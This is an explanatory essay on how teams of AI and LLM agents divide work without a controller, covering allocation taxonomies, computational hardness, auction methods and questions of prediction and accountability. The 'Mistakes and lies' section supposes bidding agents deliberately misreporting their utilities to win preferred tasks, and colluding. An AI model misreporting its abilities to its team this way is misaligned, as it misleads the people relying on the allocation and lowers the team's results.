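# Predictability and Accountability in Decentralized Task Allocation among AI Agents

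## What is decentralized task allocation, and why ask whether it is predictable and accountable?

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which member of a team does which part of a shared job. Roboticists have worked on it since the early 1990s, and Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, treat "which robot should execute which task?" as the field's central question. Allocation is decentralized when the agents decide this among themselves rather than having a single controller decide for them.

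Developers now build teams out of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and these teams, like teams of robots, have to divide their work. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) introduces its work on LLM teams with the robotics question. Anyone who hands a job to a team would like to know beforehand what the team will do, and afterwards who answers for it if the job goes wrong. If a single controller assigns the work, they can read its plan and question whoever wrote or runs the controller. A team that divides its own work may have no such plan, which makes it much less clear what to read or whom to question.

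### Agents, tasks and estimates

An agent, in the broad sense, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot or a person. An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks. In each pass through the loop, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes what happened. Ordinary software turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back in as text. Reid and colleagues use "plans" for output that we would associate with planning if a person had produced it, without implying understanding or intent. The same applies to "chooses" and "agrees" when the subject is an LLM agent.

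Gerkey and Matarić define a task as a subgoal that the team needs for its overall goal and can achieve independently of the other subgoals. Delivering a package to room 101 and watching a building's entrance for intruders are both tasks. The independence requirement rules out jobs where one part must wait for another, as a roof waits for walls. Gerkey and Matarić admit that it is a strong assumption.

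To compare candidates for a task, a team needs each agent to estimate its utility, meaning how well it expects to do the task, net of cost. If robot R can do task T with expected quality Q at expected cost C, and Q is greater than C, its utility is U = Q − C. Otherwise, U is zero. In Gerkey and Matarić's example, robot A would achieve quality 20 at cost 10 and robot B quality 15 at cost 5. Both have a utility of 10, so a team looking for an efficient assignment has no reason to prefer either.

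The team objective is the measure by which people judge the work of the whole team. A team uses individual estimates in its place because it can seldom measure its overall performance in the middle of a job and usually does not know how each possible allocation would change that performance. These estimates can be poor substitutes. Suppose two robots map the same building, and each robot's estimate includes accuracy and battery power but not the effect of blocking a corridor the other needs. Economists call such omitted effects externalities, and Gerkey and Matarić warn that they can be catastrophic.

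An orchestrator is an agent or program that splits a job and assigns the parts to others. A coordination protocol is the set of rules that determines what each agent sees, when it acts and how it claims tasks. A decentralized team has no orchestrator to assign its work, but it can have a very strict protocol, such as an auction. Someone outside the team usually writes the protocol.

### Who decides, and how the division comes about

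Writers on the subject often conflate two distinctions. The first, between centralized and decentralized allocation, is about where decisions are made. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a centralized robot team as one in which a planner with a view of the whole system assigns tasks and roles, and the planner's failure can affect the whole team. The second distinction, between explicit and emergent allocation, is about how the work comes to be divided. In explicit allocation, agents divide it through stated offers, bids, claims or agreements. An emergent division of labour arises from the agents' separate choices, without anyone designing it or agreeing to it in advance.

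A small taxi firm can illustrate all four combinations. If a dispatcher assigns each booking to a named driver, who confirms it, the allocation is centralized and explicit. If there is no dispatcher and the drivers claim bookings over a shared radio channel, it is decentralized and explicit. If there is no radio either, each driver learns where fares turn up and where rivals already wait. After some weeks one works the hospital and another the theatre, and the allocation is decentralized and emergent.

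Task allocation can be both centralized and emergent, and this is fairly common. Suppose the dispatcher decides every assignment by sending the nearest free car to each caller, but the drivers choose where to wait between fares. By the summer, one driver does nearly all the airport runs. The dispatcher may not have noticed this pattern, even though she can fully explain why she sent a particular car to a particular caller.

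The handbook chapter *Multiple Mobile Robot Systems* (Parker, 2008) keeps the two distinctions separate. It classifies control as centralized, hierarchical, decentralized or hybrid, and separately contrasts swarms, in which robots need to know little about one another, with teams that cooperate intentionally. Parker's own ALLIANCE system is hard to classify as explicit or emergent, because its robots broadcast what they are doing, which is close to claiming a task, but never negotiate. Each robot has a level of motivation for every task, which rises while the task still needs doing and drops to zero when another robot first takes it over. The robot starts the task once the level crosses a threshold.

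A reader who takes "decentralized" to mean "like an ant colony" will wrongly conclude that no team without a controller is predictable. When Gerkey and Matarić write that a system's exact behaviour is "difficult, if not impossible, to predict", they mean emergent systems. In the same paper, they analyse auctions, which can be fully decentralized, and give guarantees for them. Ullah and colleagues set up LLM teams that show how decentralized teams can differ. In one team, a commander assigns every task. In another, the agents bid and reach agreement through an auction. A further team has the same agents and the same kind of bids but no auction messages, so each agent takes the task it rates highest, and two may take the same one. Neither of the last two teams has a commander, but only the one with the auction has a way to settle conflicts.

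Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, treat centralization as a matter of degree. They define centralized coordination as keeping planning, assignment, review and the assembly of results with a controller, and decentralized coordination as leaving execution and local decisions to the agents. A number d, from 0 to 1, sets a team's place on the scale between them. The whole request goes to a centrally run group at d = 0 and to a self-organizing group at d = 1. In between, a coordinator splits the request into pieces and sends each piece to the self-organizing group with probability q. Up to d = 0.5, the pieces are small and q = 2d; above that, the pieces are larger and q = 2d − 1.

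A team can mix centrally run and self-organizing agents, but a higher d does not always mean that the self-organizing agents handle more of the work. At d = 0.5, they receive every piece. At d = 0.51, the pieces are bigger and q falls to 0.02, so the centrally run group handles nearly all of them. How much to hand over at a time and how often to do so are separate choices, and a single number cannot rank teams on both.

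### Predicting what?

Calling a team predictable is vague unless one specifies what can be predicted. One might predict at least three things, namely the team's result, how the work is divided, and what a particular agent does. For the taxi firm, these might be how many callers wait longer than ten minutes, which driver serves the airport, and whether a given driver takes the four o'clock fare.

An observer may be able to predict one target but not another. In the case of the two tied robots again, if the estimates are right, the team gets a utility of 10 whichever robot goes, so an observer can predict the result but has no basis for predicting the division of work. By contrast, a taxi firm with a fixed rota knows exactly who will drive where but cannot say how long passengers will wait on a wet Friday.

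Agents in a group respond to each other, so predictions of how each would act in isolation can't simply be added up to predict the group. Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system by this interaction, and hold that the whole shows behaviour that no individual agent's design fully predicts. For example, a driver who always returns to the street with the best recent fares is easy to predict when alone, but twenty such drivers in one town may all crowd into the same street and then all leave it.

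Different people need to predict different things. A customer may care only about the result. An administrator deciding which agent gets access to the payroll database needs to know how the work will be divided. Someone worried about one disastrous action, such as deleting a database, needs to predict individual actions, because a good average result doesn't rule out a disastrous one.

### Tracing a cause and holding someone to account

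After a failure, an investigator can ask what caused it and who has to answer for it. These questions are easy to confuse because English uses "responsible" for both. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four senses of the word: being a cause of something, having a task or duty that comes with a role, being liable to legal sanction, and being morally responsible.

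Porter and colleagues deliberately set a low bar for causal responsibility. An actor need only be a cause of the outcome, not the only cause or the main one. They count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose a passenger misses a flight because one driver went home early and another claimed the booking and then forgot it. Each lapse can be a necessary part of such a set, and so can the owner's decision to run the firm without a dispatcher. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for legal liability and moral responsibility, but it is not sufficient, since a burst tyre can cause a missed flight without being liable or morally responsible for it.

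Accountability needs a relationship between people or institutions. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European governance, gives a definition that also applies in other settings. An actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential because it separates being held to account from merely providing information. Transparency is therefore not the same as accountability. An LLM team can leave a complete trace, the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and outputs, without anyone having a duty to explain it.

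An organization can therefore find the agent at fault and still be unable to connect it to an accountable person. Reid and colleagues describe such cases, for instance when several people's agents act through one shared account. An organization can also name an accountable owner in advance, who has to answer even if nobody ever isolates a single faulty agent. In Reid and colleagues' view, an organization cannot make the agent itself answerable, because there is no way to sanction it. Porter and colleagues agree that AI systems can be causes and can have tasks, but cannot bear legal or moral responsibility. *DCFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures in LLM teams, comes with a similar warning that it is not an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability.

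Prediction and accountability are also related, because we normally hold people responsible when they had some control over what happened and some knowledge of what was likely to happen. Porter and colleagues note that the people who build and use AI meet these conditions less clearly. Delegation ordinarily makes responsibility clearer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that a delegator assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the job. But when an agent picks up an unclaimed task on its own, nobody has delegated that task to it. A person gave the job to the team as a whole, so the link between that person and the agent's act is weaker.

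### What language models change

Self-organizing LLM teams do not appear to be common. Among the organizations that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026, few deliberately connected agents to one another, and the coding products that ran several agents at once typically put an orchestrator in charge. However, they also noticed that agents working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars and code. This can happen even if nobody set out to build a team.

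The robotics approach to task allocation is an imperfect fit for LLM agents that divide work among themselves. In that approach, each candidate gives a single number so that the team can rank them. An LLM agent can just as easily offer a sentence saying that it knows databases well and would suit the migration job, and two such sentences can't be ranked on a common scale. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in using language, because agents can clarify what a task involves before they commit to it. They also point to evidence that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong. Asking for a number does not remove this problem, because the number comes from the same model. Gerkey and Matarić knew that robots' estimates would be inexact, but could treat the error as a fixed limit because they assumed engineers had already made the underlying control as reliable as possible.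 This assumption is harder to make about a language model's description of its own abilities.

Roles are also less fixed among LLM agents than among robots. Hardware determines part of a robot team's division of labour, since a robot without a gripper cannot carry boxes. An LLM agent's role may be only a paragraph of instructions, so the agent can switch from tester to programmer between steps with almost no effort, as long as it has the tools and permissions for both. Developers can also run many instances from one specification. Identical agents have little reason to differ in their estimates, so which of them read a message first may determine who does what. It also becomes harder to identify afterwards which agent was "the tester".

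The deepest difference is that agents can create tasks. The question "Which robot should execute which task?" presupposes a list of tasks, but in the decentralized regime that Peng and colleagues describe, an agent that receives a piece of work can execute it, forward it to another agent, or split it into new tasks. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) starts from the same need, for agents that discover, modify and claim tasks in natural language. Such tasks will often depend on one another, contrary to the independence assumption. They also make it harder to determine who is accountable for the work. Porter and colleagues observe that an engineer typically defines an AI system's task. When agents define the tasks, an investigator may trace a failure to an agent that did its task perfectly, and find that no person set that task.

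## What makes one allocation problem harder than another?

A laptop can find the best answer to some allocation problems in a moment. For others, no known method can reliably find the best answer once the problem gets large. A developer who wants to predict what a team will achieve needs to know which kind she has. If the problem is easy, she can compute the best allocation before the team starts and compare the team's choice with it. If it is hard, she may have only a guarantee that the result won't fall too far below the best, or no guarantee at all.

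### Three axes

Gerkey and Matarić sort allocation problems along three axes. A single-task robot (ST) does at most one task at a time, while a multi-task robot (MT) can do several at once. A single-robot task (SR) needs exactly one robot, while a multi-robot task (MR) can need more. In instantaneous assignment (IA), the team has only enough information to allocate tasks for the present. In time-extended assignment (TA), it has more, such as the full list of tasks or a model of how tasks will arrive, so it can plan ahead.

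A taxi firm can face all of these problems. A cab that carries one party at a time is a single-task robot, and a shared minibus is a multi-task robot. If the firm's cabs have four seats, a wedding party of nine is a multi-robot task. Sending cars to current callers is instantaneous assignment, and planning tomorrow's bookings tonight is time-extended assignment.

The axes give eight combinations, and a code such as ST-SR-IA names each one.

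### The easy combination

ST-SR-IA is what operations researchers call the optimal assignment problem, which they first studied as a matter of matching staff to jobs. Suppose there are m robots and n tasks. Let Uᵢⱼ be robot i's utility for task j, and let wⱼ be the priority of task j. The variable αᵢⱼ is 1 if robot i gets task j and 0 if it doesn't. The team has to choose these ones and zeros so as to

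maximize U = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Uᵢⱼ wⱼ

subject to Σᵢ αᵢⱼ = 1 for every task j, and Σⱼ αᵢⱼ = 1 for every robot i.

The sum adds up the utilities of the chosen pairs, weighted by priority. The two constraints give each task one robot and each robot one task. If the numbers of robots and tasks differ, dummy entries with a utility of zero make them equal.

The allocation with the highest total utility may not give each agent the task it does best. Suppose one agent has a utility of 10 for writing tests and 9 for writing documentation, and another has 8 and 2, with equal priorities. If the first agent writes the tests and the second writes the documentation, the total is 10 + 2 = 12. If they swap, the total is 9 + 8 = 17.

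Twenty robots can be matched to twenty tasks in more than two quintillion ways, but the Hungarian method, an algorithm from 1955, finds the best assignment without checking them all, in time proportional to mn². Gerkey and Matarić used it to solve problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second on a 700 MHz Pentium III, which was already a modest machine in 2004.

Decentralization does not by itself make a problem hard, because a team can agree on an assignment without a controller. In robot soccer, each player commonly broadcasts its utility for every role, and then all the players can run the same algorithm on the same numbers. They reach the same assignment as long as every message arrives and everyone breaks ties in the same way. Gerkey and Matarić think broadcasting is probably better than an auction for teams of up to about 200.

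### The hard combinations

The other seven combinations are all strongly NP-hard. No known method is guaranteed to find the best answer to every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Strongly" means the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small.

| Combination | Matching optimization problem | Difficulty |
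|---|---|---|
| ST-SR-IA | Optimal assignment | Polynomial time |
| ST-SR-TA | Scheduling on parallel machines | Strongly NP-hard |
| ST-MR-IA | Set partitioning | Strongly NP-hard |
| MT-SR-IA | Set partitioning, with robots and tasks swapped | Strongly NP-hard |
| ST-MR-TA | Scheduling tasks that need several machines | Strongly NP-hard |
| MT-SR-TA | The same, with robots and tasks swapped | Strongly NP-hard |
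| MT-MR-IA | Set covering | Strongly NP-hard |
| MT-MR-TA | Scheduling tasks that need several machines, on machines with several uses | Strongly NP-hard |

In ST-SR-TA, the difficulty comes from queues. When there are more tasks than robots, the team has to build a schedule for each robot, usually to minimize the weighted sum of the tasks' completion times. Giving a task to the best robot may then be a mistake, because that robot may have other tasks to finish first.

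Multi-robot tasks are hard for a different reason. The team has to compare groups of robots, and a group's utility is generally not the sum of its members' utilities. If a task requires a gripper, any group without one has zero utility for it, however good its members are at everything else. Splitting the robots into non-overlapping groups, one for each task, is a set partitioning problem. Airlines have good approximate methods for solving the same problem when they schedule crews, but Gerkey and Matarić leave open whether those methods suit robots.

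If robots can also do several tasks at once, the groups may overlap, and the problem becomes set covering. Gerkey and Matarić give the example of patrolling robots that can each watch for only a few kinds of event, such as smoke or an open door. Approximate methods for set covering do well when few groups are feasible, as when robots have different equipment or are far apart. They tend to be slow and give poor answers when equally skilled robots are all in one place. Copies of one language model working in a shared code repository are about as equal in skill and as close together as agents can be. Five such agents can form only 31 groups, few enough for a computer to list, but fifty can form about a quadrillion.

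These results concern the worst case, and people solve hard scheduling problems tolerably well every day. *Multi-robot Allocation of Tasks with Temporal and Ordering Constraints* (Gini, 2017) describes a scheduler that produced near-optimal timetables for up to 10 robots and 500 tasks in under 20 seconds, though without any theoretical guarantee. An observer who knows a team's allocation rule and its inputs can also work out who gets which task, though perhaps not how far the result will be from the best possible one. For some problems, greedy and auction methods have bounds on that distance, which depend on the problem's class.

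### When one task affects another

Gerkey and Matarić's eight combinations cover only independent tasks with independent utilities, though they also discuss cases outside this scope. A robot exploring a building may reach room C quickly from room A but slowly from room B, so its utility for visiting C depends on its other tasks. Its utility can also depend on other robots' tasks, as when one robot blocks a corridor that another needs.

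By 2013, such cases had become too important to leave out. Korsah, Stentz and Dias (2013), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, add a level above the three axes that records how utilities and tasks depend on one another. It has four classes:

- **No dependencies.** An agent's utility for a task is the same whatever else anyone does.
- **In-schedule dependencies.** The utility depends on the agent's own other tasks. An airport pickup is cheap for a driver who has just dropped someone at the airport.
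- **Cross-schedule dependencies.** The utility depends on other agents' schedules as well. The bride's car should not reach the church before the guests' car does.
- **Complex dependencies.** There are several ways to break up a task, and the dependencies between agents' schedules vary with the breakdown. A firm can take nine people to the airport in three cabs at once or in a minibus that makes two trips.

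In the complex class, the team has to choose the breakdown and the allocation together, because settling the breakdown first risks a poor result. For example, whether two minibus trips are better than three cabs depends on which drivers are free, but the team can't tell which drivers it needs until it has chosen between the minibus and the cabs.

*A Taxonomy for Task Allocation Problems with Temporal and Ordering Constraints* (Nunes, Manner and colleagues, 2016) refines the time-extended part of the original taxonomy. It separates time windows, which limit when a task may start and end, from synchronization and precedence constraints, which require tasks to start or finish together or one to end before another begins. Either kind of constraint can be hard, meaning no schedule may break it, or soft, meaning that breaking it incurs a penalty. Time windows are generally more difficult to handle.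 With them, even deciding whether an acceptable schedule exists is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method for it is known.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. Once a team has decided who does what and in what order, a computer can verify in polynomial time that the start and finish times fit together. A developer may therefore be able to check a committed plan even if she could not have found the best one.

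Roboticists still use these schemes together. Miloradovic and Papadopoulos, for instance, describe their problem as MT-MR-TA with cross-schedule dependencies and precedence constraints.

### Five coding agents and twenty subtasks

Suppose a developer gives five coding agents twenty unrelated bugs to fix. Each agent works on one bug at a time, each bug needs one agent, and there are more bugs than agents, so the problem is ST-SR-TA. The developer's goal determines the dependency class. If she cares only about the quality of each fix minus its cost, there are no dependencies and the problem is trivial. Each bug goes to the agent with the highest utility for it, even if one agent ends up with all twenty.

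If the developer also wants the fixes soon, the value of each fix depends on what else is in the same agent's queue. This in-schedule dependency makes hers a strongly NP-hard scheduling problem. There are about 95 trillion ways to share twenty bugs among five agents. For such cases, Gerkey and Matarić suggest making one optimal assignment at the start, then handing out the remaining tasks as robots become free. The result gets closer to the best answer when fewer tasks remain after the first assignment. Here fifteen of the twenty remain, so the result may not be very close.

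Now suppose that the twenty subtasks together add a login feature, and each needs the one before it. OrchestKit's *Task Dependency Patterns*, a guide to the task tools in the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in which the first task creates a user model and the next, which adds the authentication endpoints, is marked as blocked. If different agents take successive subtasks, one agent can't start until another finishes. The job is still ST-SR-TA, but its dependencies are cross-schedule, and in Nunes and colleagues' scheme it has precedence constraints.

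A class of allocation problems can be hard in general and still contain easy ones. For example, the best allocation is easier to find when the subtasks form a chain. Only one subtask can run at a time, so if handovers take no time, the team finishes earliest by giving each subtask to the agent that is fastest at it.

The chain is more vulnerable to delays, though. Nunes and colleagues call cross-schedule dependencies undesirable because an outside event that affects one robot also affects the robots that depend on it. If the third link runs an hour over, all seventeen later links start an hour late, whichever agents have them. With unrelated bugs, the same overrun would delay only the rest of one agent's queue. Most real software jobs probably lie between these extremes, with several chains that branch and join, so the team faces both a hard scheduling problem and delays that spread.

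Finally, suppose the developer says only "add a login feature" and leaves the agents to choose the subtasks. The job now has complex dependencies, because the agents can split it in more than one way. One agent might split the work by layer, into database, server and interface. Another might split it by what users do, into signing up, signing in and resetting a password. Each split produces different subtasks with different links between them, and may suit different agents.

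The other codes may change too. If one piece needs two agents, the job moves from SR to MR. Even the number twenty, which the developer supplied in the earlier versions, now depends on what the agents decide.

The agents also have to work from the same breakdown of the task. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) lists agreement, for example on which version of a plan is current, as a form of coordination separate from preventing two robots from claiming the same task. The distinction applies here because two agents can claim different subtasks and still duplicate work if those subtasks come from different breakdowns.

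### What carries over to language models

Gerkey and Matarić expected their taxonomy to apply equally well to multi-agent systems in general, and its three axes describe LLM teams. Their proofs are harder to transfer because the 2004 analysis assumes that the tasks are known and independent, and that each agent has a single numerical score for each task. A self-organizing LLM team can violate all three assumptions, with consequences that vary from case to case.

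If the agents' estimates don't share a common scale, the sum in the assignment formula is meaningless and an "optimal" allocation is undefined. If the estimates are comparable but wrong, the optimality proof still holds, but only for the reported numbers. Gerkey and Matarić use "optimal" to mean the best allocation given the information in the system, including its errors.

The harm done by agents' errors in rating themselves depends on the pattern of those errors. If each agent gets exactly one task and all priorities are equal, an agent that overrates itself by the same amount on every task does no harm, because this raises the total rating of every possible allocation equally. But an agent that overrates itself only on database work can take the database task from a better agent. If agents can take more than one task, even uniform overconfidence does harm, because the overconfident agent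 may get most of the work.

A developer who knew how large the errors can be could still prove a limit on the lost utility. If no estimate is off by more than e, and the team fills n tasks, one per agent, with equal priorities, the true total falls short of the best possible total by at most 2ne. For five agents with utilities of around 10 and errors of up to 2, that allows a loss of 20 out of roughly 50. This guarantee is weak, and it requires an error bound that someone would first have to establish for language models.

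Allocation problems also often assume that the team has a fixed number of members, but this matters less. Nunes and colleagues note that research on vehicle routing mostly assumes an unlimited supply of vehicles, which is unrealistic for robots. An unlimited supply is more realistic for LLM agents, because a developer can start another copy whenever the budget allows. The routing objective of using as few vehicles as possible suits this situation.

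Dependencies between tasks cause more difficulty, but much depends on whether the agents declare them. Coding agents can do so with the Claude Code tools that OrchestKit describes, which let an agent create tasks, record which ones block others, and look up what is blocking a given task. Declared dependencies make the problem harder, but someone can still write it down and analyse it. The developer mainly loses guarantees about quality. Nunes and colleagues point out that without constraints, and with utilities of a suitable form, simple greedy methods stay within a constant factor of the best result, whereas time windows make efficient approximations hard to design. Gini found very little theoretical analysis of how good decentralized solutions are when tasks have temporal or ordering constraints.

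Undeclared dependencies make allocation harder than declared ones do. For example, two agents may each rewrite a function that relies on the same undocumented date format. The task list shows no link between the functions, so any proof based on the list doesn't apply to the work the agents are actually doing. Gerkey and Matarić observe that bundling all the entangled subtasks into one large task for a group only moves the difficulty to estimating how well each possible group would do the combined task.

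Allocation is hardest when there is no known task list. The assignment formula sums over tasks, so without a list there is nothing to maximize, and a guarantee such as "at least half of the best total" is meaningless. Korsah and colleagues' complex class does not fully solve this problem. A solver can compare task breakdowns only if someone has listed them or written rules for generating them, and a language model can produce a breakdown that nobody anticipated. Once the agents have written a list, they can allocate it optimally, but the list itself may be poor. For example, it may not include checking that the login page is secure.

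A developer can recover some of the guarantees by having the agents agree on a breakdown and mark the dependencies first, then freeze the breakdown while they allocate the work. The team then has a fixed list of subtasks in a known class, so whatever robotics has proved about that class applies, subject to the quality of the estimates. But in the complex class, the best breakdown depends on who is available to do the work, so freezing it early may rule out the best result. The agents will also learn things as they work. If one of them discovers halfway through that a subtask is unnecessary, the team can either continue with a list it knows to be wrong or reopen the list. Reopening it voids the earlier guarantee and may move work that other agents have planned around. Gini warns that in centralized replanning, a new solution may reallocate tasks that already had an owner.

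## How do auctions divide work, and what do they guarantee?

Once a team has a fixed list of tasks, its agents can divide the list by bidding. Roboticists use "auction" for several procedures with very different guarantees. One procedure only sets the order in which agents exchange messages and guarantees nothing about the resulting assignment, while another finds the best possible assignment if the bids are accurate.

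### The contract net protocol

Reid G. Smith published the contract net protocol in 1980, and it is still the standard model of bidding among software agents. In this protocol, an agent with a task to hand out acts as manager and announces the task to the others. Agents that could do the task send bids, and the manager awards it to the bidder it ranks highest. The winner, now the contractor, does the work and reports the result. These roles are temporary, and a contractor can become a manager by splitting its task and announcing the parts.

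The contract net protocol doesn't specify how bidders choose their bids or how the manager ranks them, so the protocol itself guarantees no level of performance. In *COALESCE*, a proposal for outsourcing work between LLM agents, Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025) add that contract net can flood a large system with messages and handles failed tasks crudely. They also expect language models' proposals to be hard to evaluate, partly because a model's performance varies from run to run.

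### Greedy assignment

To guarantee anything about its outcome, an auction needs a rule for picking winners. The simplest is the greedy rule, which assigns the agent-task pair with the highest utility, removes that agent and task from the list, and repeats.

Suppose agent A is worth 10 on task 1 and 9 on task 2, agent B is worth 9 on task 1 and 1 on task 2, and each agent gets one task. The greedy rule gives task 1 to A, which leaves task 2 for B, and the total is 10 + 1 = 11. If A and B swapped tasks, the total would be 9 + 9 = 18.

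Greedy assignment always reaches at least half of the best total. Each greedy choice uses up one agent and one task, so it can block at most two pairs of the best assignment. Those pairs were still available when the rule made its choice, so neither can be worth more than the pair it chose. In the example, choosing A's pair worth 10 blocks two pairs worth 9 each. The argument requires that each agent takes one task, that no utility is negative, and that no agent's utility depends on what the others do.

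Half is the worst case for the greedy rule. Gerkey and Matarić mention anecdotal evidence that it works extremely well on typical robot problems, but they knew of no analysis that predicted how well.

The guarantee is weaker when tasks arrive one at a time. Gerkey and Matarić's MURDOCH system auctions each new task to the fittest free robot, which then keeps it, so the result can depend on the order in which tasks arrive. If task 2 arrives first, A takes it, B later gets task 1, and the team gets 18. If task 1 arrives first, the team gets 11.

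Gerkey and Matarić put MURDOCH's guarantee at a third of what a planner who knew all the tasks in advance could achieve. They add that no method can guarantee more without reassigning robots or having a model of the tasks to come. The guarantee rests on a 1993 theorem by Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs, which only covers utilities that behave like distances, meaning that none can be larger than the sum of the others around the same loop of agents and tasks. Without that condition, the result can be far worse than a third. Suppose task 1 is worth 2 to agent A and 1 to agent B, and task 2 then arrives, worth 100 to A and nothing to B. MURDOCH's rule gives task 1 to A and achieves a total of 2, while the best assignment achieves 101. A coding agent may well be fifty times as useful on one task as on another, so a developer shouldn't rely on the one-third guarantee.

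### Prices

The greedy rule does badly in the example because A takes task 1 without regard to how much B needs it. Prices can correct this. In Dimitri Bertsekas's auction algorithm, every task starts with a price of zero. An agent without a task calculates its profit on each task (its utility minus the current price) and bids for the most profitable one. Its bid raises the price by the difference between its best and second-best profits, plus a small minimum increment, ε. The bidder takes the task from any agent that held it, and that agent must bid again. The auction ends when every agent has a task.

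With ε = 0.25, the example takes three bids:

| Bidder | Profit on task 1 | Profit on task 2 | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 0 = 10 | 9 − 0 = 9 | Raises task 1 to 1.25 |
| B | 9 − 1.25 = 7.75 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Raises task 1 to 8.25 |
| A | 10 − 8.25 = 1.75 | 9 − 0 = 9 | Raises task 2 to 7.50 |

B ends with task 1 and A with task 2, for a total of 18.

With n agents and n tasks, the total utility of the final assignment is always within nε of the best possible. The total utility of any assignment equals the agents' profits plus the prices of all the tasks, and those prices add up to the same sum however the tasks are assigned. When the auction ends, each agent's profit is within ε of the most it could make at those prices, so no other assignment can be better by more than ε per agent. In the example, nε is 0.5 and all the utilities are whole numbers, so an assignment within nε of the best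 must be the best.

A smaller increment gives a tighter guarantee but a longer auction. Gerkey and Matarić say the running time is usually proportional to the largest utility divided by the increment. The increment can't be zero, because two agents indifferent between the same two tasks could then outbid each other forever without raising a price.

### Bundles

The consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How introduced in 2009, lets an agent take several tasks. It doesn't need a manager, as contract net does, or a way to keep every agent informed of current prices, as the price auction does. Each agent keeps its own list of the highest bid it knows of for each task and who made it. The agents alternate between two phases.

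In the first phase, each agent builds a bundle by repeatedly adding the task that would raise its own score the most, as long as its bid beats the highest bid on its list for that task. In the second phase, neighbouring agents compare lists and keep the higher bid for each task. An agent that has lost a task drops it, along with every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would do the lost task. It then starts adding tasks again.

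If the agents' communication network is connected, they agree on a conflict-free assignment after a limited number of exchanges, and its total value is at least half that of the best possible assignment. The guarantee also requires diminishing returns, meaning that taking on one task must never make another worth more to the same agent. This condition often fails. For example, a coding agent that has read a module to fix one bug can fix the next bug in it with less work.

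With one task per agent, the algorithm gives 11 in the two-agent example. A and B both bid on task 1, B learns that A has bid more, and B switches to task 2, so the agents agree on the greedy assignment.

### What the bids determine

Now suppose that B wrongly reports a utility of 12 for task 2, when the true figure is 1. Based on the reported utilities, giving task 1 to A and task 2 to B is worth 22, and swapping the tasks is worth 18. The price auction therefore chooses the first assignment. When the agents do the work, A delivers 10 and B delivers 1, so the team gets 11. The auction's guarantee still holds because it applies only to the reported utilities.

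Anyone who has the bids and the full rules of an auction, including how it breaks ties and who bids first, can compute which agent gets each task before the work starts. Predicting how good the work will be requires knowing how accurate the bids are, and the auction doesn't provide that information.

An error in a bid may do no harm until it grows slightly larger, and then do a lot. B could report anything up to 7 for task 2 and the team would still get 18. At 8, the two assignments tie, and above 8 the total drops to 11. Someone who knows that B usually exaggerates by about six or seven points would also need to know A's bids to tell whether it matters.

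An auction also leaves a log of who bid for each task, how much they bid, and who won. If task 2 goes badly, an investigator can see that B won it with a bid of 12 and compare that bid with what B delivered, but can't tell from the log how B arrived at 12.

### Mistakes and lies

B's bid was a mistake, but bidders can also misreport on purpose to get a task they prefer. Suppose each agent cares only about the value of its own task. In the best assignment, A has task 2, worth 9, but it would rather have task 1, worth 10. If A reports that task 2 is worth nothing to it, the assignment with the highest reported total gives it task 1. A gains 1, but the team's total falls by 7, to 11 again. Someone reading the log couldn't tell A's lie from an honest report that it can't do task 2.

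Economists have designed truthful mechanisms, in which no bidder can gain by lying. The best known is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which chooses the assignment with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the loss it causes the others by taking part. If A lies to get task 1, B's value falls from the 9 it would have had alone to 1, so A pays 8 and keeps only 2. If A is honest, B still gets 9, so A pays nothing and keeps 9, which now makes telling the truth the better choice for A.

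The same mechanism doesn't correct B's mistake. B believes that task 2 is worth 12 to it. A gets task 1 whether or not B takes part, so B owes nothing and expects a gain of 12. B is already reporting what it believes, and no payment rule can make it report something it doesn't know.

Truthful mechanisms have limits, even at preventing lies. Bhatt and colleagues note that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments may leave the auctioneer with a surplus or a deficit, and that bidders can defeat the mechanism by colluding. The payments also assume an optimal assignment, so honesty may no longer be the best strategy in the hard classes of problem, where a team has to settle for an approximate assignment. Payments also deter only agents that act to keep their money. A developer who runs five copies of one model has little reason to expect them to cheat one another for credits, so mistakes are probably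 her bigger worry. If the agents belong to competing firms, she has to worry about both cheating and mistakes.

### Language models as bidders

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (Ismayilov, Wen and colleagues, 2025) separates estimating utilities from allocating tasks in an experiment with language models. The experiment used 100 random 20-by-20 grids, each with obstacles, two to six agents and as many goals as agents. Each agent ranked all the goals and announced its ranking. If two agents wanted the same goal, the one with the lower index number got it. There was no auction, but the agents still had to judge who should go where. The outcome measure was the number of steps until the last agent reached its goal.

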